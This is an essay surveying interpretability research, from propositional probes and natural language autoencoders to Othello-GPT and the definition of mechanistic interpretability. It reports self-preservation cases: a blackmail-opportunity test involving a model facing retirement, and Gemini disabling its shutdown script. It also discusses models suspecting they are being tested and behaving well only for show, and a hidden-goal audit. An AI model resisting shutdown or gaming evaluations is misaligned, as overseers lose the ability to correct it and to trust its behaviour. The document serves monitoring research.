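Even for beliefs, evidence of use can be misleading. The ROME paper edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that its belief had changed. But Chalmers notes that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably make the connection in both directions. The edit may only have changed what the model associates with the words "Eiffel Tower".

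### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) extracts whole propositions from a model's activations as it processes text such as "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru."

A name probe looks at the activations at each token and reports either a name or nothing. A country probe does the same for countries. The researchers then have to work out who lives where. They build on an earlier finding that each activation is roughly the sum of a vector f for the word and a vector b for the pair it belongs to:

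activation at "Greg" ≈ f(Greg) + b(pair 1)

activation at "Italy" ≈ f(Italy) + b′(pair 1)

The pair vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" are similar in the binding subspace, a small part of activation space, while those for "Greg" and "Peru" are not. For each country, the method picks the name with the most similar pair vector, which gives LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

To find the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two pairs, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then looked for small changes to the activations that restored the right answers. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough. Swapping the values of those dimensions between two names also swapped the model's answers about the two people, so the model uses the information they hold.

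They trained the probes on simple sentences about two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model directly. The score is the number of correct propositions in the output, divided by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the correct list combined. If the output has five of the six correct propositions and one wrong one, it scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

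| Test | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish translations, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.68 | 0.00 |

In the last two tests, the model gave wrong answers while its activations still contained much of the information in the text. A monitor could use this to detect when a model's answers depart from the text it was given. The probes also made many small errors that the scores don't show. They got all six propositions right for only 55% of the ordinary stories and 9% of the Spanish texts in the last test. In a further test for gender stereotypes, the probes were also biased, though less than the model's answers.

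The method works only in a small, closed world. Each probe chooses from a fixed list of 14 to 60 words, and when the text mentioned three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The method also doesn't detect the relation between the person and the country. It outputs "LivesIn" whenever it finds a country, and it assigns every country to somebody. If the text were only "Greg has never lived in Italy", it would output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) as long as it detected both names. It therefore couldn't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", even though it can tell which concepts belong together.

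The output also doesn't establish that the model believes what the passage says. Feng and colleagues describe it as the model's beliefs about the passage, but it could equally be a record of the passage's content. Someone reading a novel can keep track of where the characters live without believing that they exist.

A thought log would also have to record changes in the model's beliefs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested this with texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of several boxes. Probes showed that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in the residual stream at the final token. The information may be spread over earlier positions, or the model may compute a box's contents only when they are needed. In either case, researchers couldn't read a full list of the model's beliefs from the final token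 alone.

### Putting activations into words

A propositional probe can output only the propositions its designers planned for. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in English, which can express almost any proposition or attitude.

In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations from conversations in which the assistant was instructed to reply in a certain way, such as by discussing quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues' "activation oracles" are trained to do the same after learning to reconstruct the text that an activation came from. Both methods need training examples with known answers, and in both the question can suggest an answer.

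Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained some activation oracles at Anthropic and found that the oracles' answers included invented content and that results were unstable. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced an invented, unrelated story about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

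Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions or known answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

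fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the resulting text reads like entries in a thought log. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model already intended to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

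In another test, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbaliser's text to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd answers more common. They take this as evidence that the text had correctly described a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the result shows only that the model's internal state affects the choice. Steering would have the same effect whether that state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain outputs. The model's behaviour in this test was also fragile, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

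The same problem affects a more important use of NLAs, finding out whether a model suspects that someone is testing it. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to retire it was having an affair, and could have used this to blackmail him. The model declined, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion, but the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

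Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA reported suspicion where they expected it. The NLA flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, but more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the rate, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

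Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would pass all these checks. Believing "someone is testing me" gives a model a much clearer reason to behave well for show than believing "this prompt looks artificial". To tell the two beliefs apart, researchers would need cases where only one is true, such as an artificial-sounding prompt from an ordinary user.

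### Invented content

NLAs often make false claims about the text the model is reading. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so they read the output for its themes. They learned these rules from claims that can be checked against the text, and the rules may not work as well for claims about what the model believes or plans.

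Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld point out that a sentence can identify an activation even if it wrongly explains what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar system. His system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he thought this mostly confirmed that the system could convert activations to text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

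*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested NLAs that had started out with deliberately bad descriptions, such as saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, one of these NLAs reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, so larger models may behave differently. If the result holds for them too, a good reconstruction score is very weak evidence that an NLA's descriptions are true.

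Other results suggest that the descriptions produced by normally trained NLAs aren't just guesses. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and the descriptions mostly named the target word (here, "queen"). No text had produced these combined activations, so the verbaliser must have been responding to the activation values.

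*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts such as a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbaliser that writes these descriptions is also a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it might draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain, so it might have worked out the blogger's age by itself.

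Restricting the tool's possible outputs reduces this risk. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores a fixed set of candidate concepts against an activation instead of generating free text, and checks that the ranking changes when the researchers substitute a different activation. This method can't generate a fabricated explanation, but it returns concepts rather than propositions.

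Researchers disagree about whether to call such methods mechanistic. Barez and colleagues include LatentQA in their survey of mechanistic interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbaliser a "non-mechanistic" black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words. As with sparse autoencoders, it makes more sense to classify the findings than the methods. An untested description is only a hypothesis about what the model represents. The rhyme experiment gives causal evidence about an internal state, though it doesn't show how the state arose or how it affects the next line.

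### Objections to attributing beliefs

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Many people would object that a language model has no thoughts or beliefs, because it lacks consciousness, understanding or a mind.

Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining "generalised" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. This lets the research go ahead, but if a thermostat has goals, then saying that a model has one tells us little about what it will do. A useful log entry would also have to include how flexibly the model pursues the goal and which other behaviour depends on it.

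Another version of the objection is that models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers replies that people make mistakes too, and that a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, it may have no settled belief, and a log should record that.

What someone believes may also depend on their surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Someone there could be internally identical to a person on Earth, but their beliefs about "water" would be about XYZ. If Putnam is right, activations alone aren't enough to determine what a model believes.

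Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or logging only "narrow" content, which depends on internal states alone. With narrow content, the log would record a belief about "the clear liquid around here" rather than about water. Narrow content also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition better, since they want explanations of the network by itself. Two identical networks given the same input will produce the same probabilities even if their environments differ, so narrow content should be enough to explain those probabilities.

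Chalmers accepts that a network's weights and input may in principle explain everything it outputs, which a sceptic might take to show that belief and desire are unnecessary. But people might be unable to follow such an explanation, and it wouldn't give the system's reasons. It could also miss generalisations. Two chess programs with completely different circuits may both want to win and both judge that the same move wins, and anyone who knows this can predict that both will make it.

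This reply works only if the belief predicts more than the behaviour that led someone to propose it. If the chatbot refused because it believed the user didn't own the lock, it should become more willing to help when the user gives convincing evidence of ownership. Changing the internal state that supposedly holds the belief should have the same effect, and should also affect the chatbot's answers to related requests, such as how to copy the key.

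## Whether non-mechanistic findings can serve as inputs to mechanistic work

A researcher may suspect that the chatbot refused because it believed the user didn't own the lock. Even if she is wrong about the belief, she can use the suspicion to decide which prompts to compare and what kind of internal state to look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the approaches they exclude from mechanistic interpretability could serve as inputs to it, but they don't explain how.

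A non-mechanistic finding can play three roles in mechanistic work. It can pick out a behaviour to explain, as when someone notices that the chatbot refuses questions about locks but answers questions about safes. It can supply the variables for a hypothesis, such as "harmful" or "owns the lock". Or it can help to check a finished explanation, for example by showing whether the chatbot responds to new requests as the explanation predicts. A mistake in choosing the behaviour mostly wastes time, but a wrong variable can end up in the explanation and will stay there if the check is careless.

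Barez and colleagues say that odd behaviour can prompt a mechanistic investigation and that behavioural tests can help validate its results. They also describe researchers who use a model's internals to guess where a behaviour came from, then check the guess by searching the training data.

### Why a causal test needs a hypothesis

An interchange intervention, which swaps an internal value between two runs, can show that a prediction was wrong, but someone has to make the prediction first. In the network that added three digits, the researcher could work out that the answer should change from 6 to 12 only because she had already proposed that certain neurons held a + b. Without a proposal, she would have no expected outputs to compare with the results, however many swaps she ran.

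Automated searches need less from the researcher. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wanted to discover mechanisms without guessing them first. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature affects a chosen measure m of the model's output. If a is the feature's activation on one input and a′ its activation on another, then

effect of the feature ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a′ − a)

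Suppose m rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature's activation, which is 1 for "The teacher" and 4 for "The teachers". The estimated effect is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. This calculation takes little enough compute to do for every feature at once, and the features with the largest effects become the nodes of a circuit.

Researchers still have to choose m and the pairs of inputs. To study grammar, Marks and colleagues used pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and measured how strongly the model preferred one verb form to the other. The search found the relevant features automatically, but the idea that grammatical number mattered came from human grammar.

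Marks and colleagues started from human grammatical categories but found that the small language model Pythia-70M handled two of them in much the same way. In "The athlete that the managers like", a relative clause separates the subject from the verb that follows, while in "The secretaries near the cars", a prepositional phrase does. In both cases the model used features that detect the boundaries of such phrases. The circuit they drew for relative clauses was small enough to read, with 86 nodes, but it recovered only about 21% of the model's performance on the task.

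Researchers can automate the choice of behaviour. Marks and colleagues grouped passages by how similar the model's activations or gradients were. This gave them thousands of behaviours, and they found a circuit for each. The circuit for one seemingly single behaviour, predicting the word "to", contained two mechanisms. One feature promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another promoted it after the object of a verb or preposition. Marks and colleagues say evaluating these groups and circuits is still an open problem.

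A model's written reasoning can also suggest hypotheses, as Gemini's did when the model disabled its shutdown script. But a researcher who relied on Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would have looked for a carried 1, which Anthropic's researchers didn't find.

### Othello-GPT

Researchers have studied one borrowed set of variables in unusual depth, in a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

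Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The network saw only lists of moves and had no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen.

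A person working out the legal moves would keep track of the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. This suggested that the network tracked the board, but a probe with a hidden layer can do some calculation of its own, so it might have computed part of the board itself.

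To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

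This was a strong check because the rules of Othello determined the right answer. Confirming only that the probe's output changed would have been circular, since Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations to change it.

### From "black or white" to "mine or yours"

Neel Nanda thought that adjusting activations until a complex probe gives the desired answer might be too powerful a method, because it could push the network far from its normal state. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he recounts using activation patching to look for parts of the network he could interpret, and noticing neurons that fired on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves.

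The pattern made sense if the network represented discs as "mine" and "yours". Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves under the same rules, so tracking which player is black would do little to improve its predictions.

A little algebra shows why linear probes had failed. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If m is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, then

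c = m × p

A network can store m and p as separate directions, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, not their product. Knowing m alone doesn't help predict c either, because the relation between them reverses on every move. Nanda suspected that the more complex probe had extracted both values and combined them, so that part of the calculation happened in the probe.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) confirmed the simpler description. At the best layer, a linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" was 99.6% accurate, while one for "black, white or empty" reached about 75%. Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's representation of a square just by adding the probe's direction to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than the original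 method's 0.12.

The board squares were the right place to start, but describing them as "black or white" was wrong and led Li and colleagues to conclude that the representation seemed essentially non-linear. Their interventions worked anyway, so a successful intervention can show that a network uses some information without showing that the researcher's description matches how the network represents it. Nanda and colleagues call the danger of such a mismatch "projecting our preconceptions".

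More interventions with the same probe might not have exposed the mistake. Nanda found it by studying individual neurons, though he was also looking for a linear representation because he expected networks to use them. Olah had independently predicted that the original probe was doing extra calculation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected the representation to be non-linear.

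### From variables to mechanisms

Once researchers know which directions represent the board, they can study how the network computes and uses it. Nanda compares the board to a checkpoint in the middle of the computation. One set of circuits computes the board from the moves, and another computes the next move from the board.

Empty squares were the easiest to explain, since a square is empty until somebody plays there. Nanda and colleagues used the network's weights to work out what the first layer's attention heads pass on when a move has been played. The average cosine similarity between this signal and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square was −0.862 across the 60 playable squares, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% just before the first layer's attention to 98.9% just after it. These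 results show how the network computes one of its variables, which the original probes couldn't show.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied how later layers use the board, with decision trees that describe when each neuron is active. Under a typical rule, a neuron might be active when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move. Simple trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

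Singh and colleagues then removed the neurons whose rules matched a particular pattern. If the rules were right, this should hurt predictions where that pattern makes a move legal, but have less effect where a different pattern makes the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the average probability of the move fell by 0.062 where the matching pattern made it legal and by 0.031 where a different pattern did. The probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the matching cases and 8% of the others. The effect was fairly specific but far from complete, and they conclude that other mechanisms must also contribute.

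Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this. From about halfway through a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so those predictions can't have depended on the complete board. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.112 errors per position compared with 1.988 without an edit. The editing test alone could have suggested that the board representation fully explained the network's predictions.

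Board representations also appear in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. However, Othello is an unusually favourable case because researchers can use its rules to work out which variables to try and what should happen when they edit them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who decoded the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2. These variables are promising for explaining how the model answers questions about geography or history, but researchers have no comparable rules for predicting exactly how its answers should change if they edit a city's coordinates.

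### Human judgements about features

In the Othello work, people proposed the variables before anyone tested them. Marks and colleagues also tried the reverse order, using a causal search to find features and then asking a person to interpret them.

They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these data, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one. To see which it had learned, they tested it on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. It got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

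They then applied a method they call SHIFT. A causal search found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. For each one, a person looked at the texts that activated it most and at how removing it changed the model's predictions. The person judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as one that promoted words associated with women, and the researchers set those to zero. They could then also retrain the classifier on the original biographies.

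| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last row shows the results with labels that separate gender from profession. Removing features and retraining came close to these results without such labels. Marks and colleagues also used those labels to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. This matched the 88.5% accuracy achieved with human judgements, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. A method that classified the biographies using only their similarity to a set of concepts reached 83.3% accuracy.

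So the person's judgements were accurate enough to be useful, even though they came from reading examples and not from a full account of the circuit. The test was somewhat easy because the researchers had built the gender confound into the data and knew what to look for. It also doesn't show exactly how the classifier used each feature. A person could correctly judge that a feature has nothing to do with nursing and still misunderstand what it does.

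Having a person judge every feature also limits how far the method scales. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same biographies to test a newer method that needs fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time. Fewer features are easier to check carefully, but a person still has to decide which ones to include.

### When an input misleads

The ROME researchers used activation patching to find where a model stores facts before editing them. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the location such tests identify is a poor guide to the best place to edit a fact. Barez and colleagues cite this work when they warn that even a causally validated mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control.

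The same result is also a reason not to infer where a model stores a fact from where an edit succeeds, though a successful edit can suggest where to look. Changing a layer might make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by overriding information from elsewhere, even if that layer doesn't normally store the tower's location.

Intervening on a subspace of a network's activations can mislead in a related way. Also in 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping values in a subspace changes the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. As in the example of the disconnected gender neuron, the researcher thinks she has found the variable the model uses, when she has created a new way to influence the output.

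In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations could also meet it. They also said that Makelov and colleagues had seen illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated their subspaces. Even if both points are right, they don't make a successful swap sufficient evidence by itself, and the later work on parasite features found similar problems in real language models.

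A correct non-mechanistic finding can still leave the mechanism unexplained. The auditing-game players who found a hidden goal by searching the training data learned which goal to look for inside the network, but not how the network represents it or how it affects the model's answers.

### Do human concepts hide what networks use?

Researchers who take most of their hypotheses from human concepts may keep finding those concepts and miss everything else. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary, and proposed inventing new words for concepts that people and machines don't share.

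Othello-GPT gives some support to this worry. Describing squares as "black or white" seemed so natural that nobody had thought to question it, and it hid a simple representation. But humans could still understand the better description, "mine or yours". Nanda found it and got his main results in about 20 hours, and people who know the game can grasp it immediately.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the claim that people and sufficiently capable networks will learn the same concepts from the weaker claim that people can learn a network's concepts if someone explains them well. Only the weaker claim has to be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, and a researcher can accept it while expecting many networks to use unfamiliar concepts.

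Work on AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, supports the weaker claim. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts that seemed to be new to human chess, then showed four grandmasters example positions with AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters got better at solving similar positions. However, the researchers had kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable. The improvement also doesn't prove that the grandmasters learned exactly the concepts AlphaZero uses.

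Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that interpreting a network should require only minimal knowledge of its subject. They hope that researchers could, for instance, learn new things about proteins by studying a network trained on them. In Othello, knowing the rules was essential. Without them, Nanda would have seen a neuron that fired on alternate moves and had little idea why. The rules are short, so perhaps this counts as minimal knowledge, but language models are trained on subjects where even experts disagree about which variables matter.

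We can't infer from the published successes how often human concepts are good enough, because researchers are more likely to notice and report a representation they can name. Barez and colleagues define concepts to include those with no natural human description, which they say remain underexplored. Methods such as grouping passages by a model's activations may help find them, but people would still have to interpret the results and might again settle for the nearest familiar idea.

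### Testing an input before relying on it

A hypothesis can come from a probe, a chain of thought or a guess. Its origin doesn't have to appear in the final explanation, but it does affect what counts as new evidence. Suppose a researcher reads some conversations and notices that a chatbot becomes more willing to explain lock picking when users say they have lost their keys. She proposes that the chatbot represents whether the user owns the lock. The same conversations can't confirm her proposal, because she made it to fit them.

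She would have to intervene on the supposed ownership state during different requests, including some where ownership shouldn't matter, such as a request for a bomb recipe. If the intervention also makes the chatbot provide the recipe, she may have found a general switch for refusals.

She could also test a rival description, as Nanda did with "mine or yours". The chatbot might represent whether the user has given an innocent reason, with ownership being just one example. A locksmith practising on a customer's lock has an innocent reason but doesn't own the lock, while someone who wants to trap a housemate in a room may own the lock and still intend harm. If the internal state follows the reason rather than ownership in both cases, she should change her hypothesis.

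After these tests, she might have good evidence that the chatbot uses a particular variable, but for a mechanistic explanation she would still have to trace how the network computes and uses it. She should also remove the variable and see which refusals remain, because the chatbot, like Othello-GPT late in a game, may have another way to reach the same answer.

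## What a sharp boundary gains and costs, compared with grading each claim

Suppose a researcher finds a sparse autoencoder feature that is most active in formal letters. She amplifies it while a chatbot answers everyday questions, and the chatbot's tone becomes formal. If she did this to understand the chatbot, her work is mechanistic interpretability by Google DeepMind's definition, but not by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, because she can't say how the feature changes the words. Some researchers would rather grade what she has shown than decide whether it counts as mechanistic interpretability.

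### What a strict definition is for

A strict definition lets readers know what an author commits to by calling an explanation "mechanistic". If everyone used the word as Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose, a developer who read that a model's refusal had a mechanistic explanation would know what the researchers claimed to have shown, and that she could object by finding a missing step or a failed prediction. If the word covers any study of weights or activations, she learns only that the researchers examined the model's internals.

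A sharp boundary also gives researchers one goal to judge methods against. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they drew their boundary partly to make claims about how well particular methods work. Barez and colleagues describe the confusion that results without a common standard. Researchers judge autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change what a model does, yet people use all three to steer models.

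One drawback of a sharp boundary is that readers may discount useful work outside it. For example, a funder who treated "mechanistic" as a mark of quality would have undervalued the steering in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit.

A sharp boundary also gives no credit for partial results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to meet all four conditions, so one that traces nine steps out of ten is excluded just as a correlation is. On a strict reading, even the explanation of induction heads fails. Their rubric for comparing methods has a middle grade for methods that explain part of a network, but their definition does not.

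Authors may also claim the label for work that doesn't meet a strict definition, just as they can with a loose one. A strict definition makes false claims easier to expose, but it also makes the label rarer and therefore more attractive. Whether an explanation has "no gaps" depends on the question it answers, so an author can meet that standard by narrowing the question.

### Two lessons from the boundary of science

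Philosophers have tried since antiquity to say what separates science from everything else. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argues that none of the criteria they have proposed deserves acceptance.

Aristotle required scientific knowledge to be certain and to include causes. By that standard, astronomers who predicted the positions of planets without saying what moved them were closer to craftsmen than to scientists. Galileo and Newton still required certainty but no longer required causes. Newton said he would have liked to know the cause of gravity, but he thought his theory was scientific without it. By the mid-nineteenth century most thinkers accepted that science is never certain, so they tried to define it by its method instead, but they couldn't agree on what that method was.

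Laudan says a criterion should fit the cases that nearly everyone agrees on, mark a difference in how well supported beliefs are, and be precise enough to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions fit the agreed cases only if "no gaps" is read leniently, which makes them less precise. Their causal and falsifiable conditions concern the quality of the evidence, but their model-level condition mostly reflects what the field happened to study.

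Still, Laudan's conclusion applies only partly to mechanistic interpretability. It depends on how varied the sciences are, and mechanistic interpretability is supposed to be a search for one kind of explanation. Any sensible definition of science includes Newton's theory of gravity, but one can reasonably say that Newton gave a law without a mechanism. Similarly, someone can deny that a probe gives a mechanistic explanation without denying that it is good science.

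Laudan also accepts that people could stipulate a definition of science when there were few developed sciences for it to conflict with. Mechanistic interpretability may have been in that position in 2021. It now has a large literature whose authors use the term in different ways, so a new definition has to conflict with how some of them use it.

Not all philosophers accepted Laudan's verdict either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* recounts how his paper prompted a series of replies and eventually a revival of the subject. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* agrees with him that no single criterion will work, but argues that there are several distinct questions about where science ends, each with its own answer. The same seems true of interpretability. Whether a developer can rely on a probe as an alarm is a different question from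 whether anyone has explained a circuit, and one boundary is unlikely to settle both.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asks what scientists gain by separating science from non-science. He uses "boundary-work" for the way scientists credit science with selected qualities to set it apart from its rivals. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures in Victorian London, when British scientists had few jobs and poor facilities. Tyndall competed with the church for authority over nature and with engineers for credit for new technology. When clergymen held national days of prayer against disease, he backed a proposal to direct the prayers at one hospital and compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. Engineers were a different sort of rival because they had steam engines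 and telegraphs to show for their work. Gieryn concludes that scientists can make science look empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best supports their claim to authority or money.

Much of Gieryn's account fits mechanistic interpretability, since Olah coined the name to win over sceptics. But a distinction can be sound even when it serves the people who draw it. The flaws in saliency maps, for example, were a good reason to separate them from circuits. The account is more useful as a reason to suspect any condition that matches what a community already does and has little other support. The model-level condition is the most obvious one to question.

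### Matching words to evidence

Joshi and colleagues would have authors state exactly what they measured, and then check that their conclusions claim no more than that. For this they use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If h is the activation of the tone feature and y is the tone of the reply, the rungs are:

- Association: does the feature's activation help to predict the tone? That is, does P(y | h) differ from P(y)?
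- Intervention: does setting the feature to a chosen value v change the tone on average? That is, does P(y | do(h = v)) differ from P(y)? Here "do" means that the researcher sets the value herself.
- Counterfactual: would this particular formal reply have been casual if the feature had been off?

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. For example, amplifying the feature might make replies more formal on average, even if a particular reply was formal only because the user wrote formally.

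Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one value changed, whereas doctors cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Counterfactuals therefore seem much easier to study in networks than in medicine, though Joshi and colleagues argue that someone must still specify what stays fixed. They leave open when activation patching answers a counterfactual question.

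They also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of papers outruns the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026, chosen to cover the main methods but not sampled systematically. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, read the papers, extracted the claims and gave each one a rung for its method and a rung for its wording. In the codebook, probing is on rung 1, patching and steering are on rung 2, and tests of necessity or uniqueness are on rung 3. "Predicts" is a rung 1 word, "mediates" is rung 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" are rung 3. The score for each claim was

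gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

If the researcher with the tone feature wrote that it "represents" formality, her gap would be 3 − 2 = 1.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 86 had no gap between wording and evidence, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. So 53.5% of the claims could be read as going beyond their evidence. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, which suggests that limited space doesn't fully explain the gaps. The rate averaged 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers.

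These figures depend heavily on the coder. Seven language models, again including Opus 4.5, classified the same claims with the same codebook. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 on the method and 0.56 on the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 beforehand. One model found a gap in 34.4% of claims and another in 65.6%, while Opus 4.5 found one in 41.9% this time. The models may also share biases from their training data, so their agreement is limited evidence that they were right.

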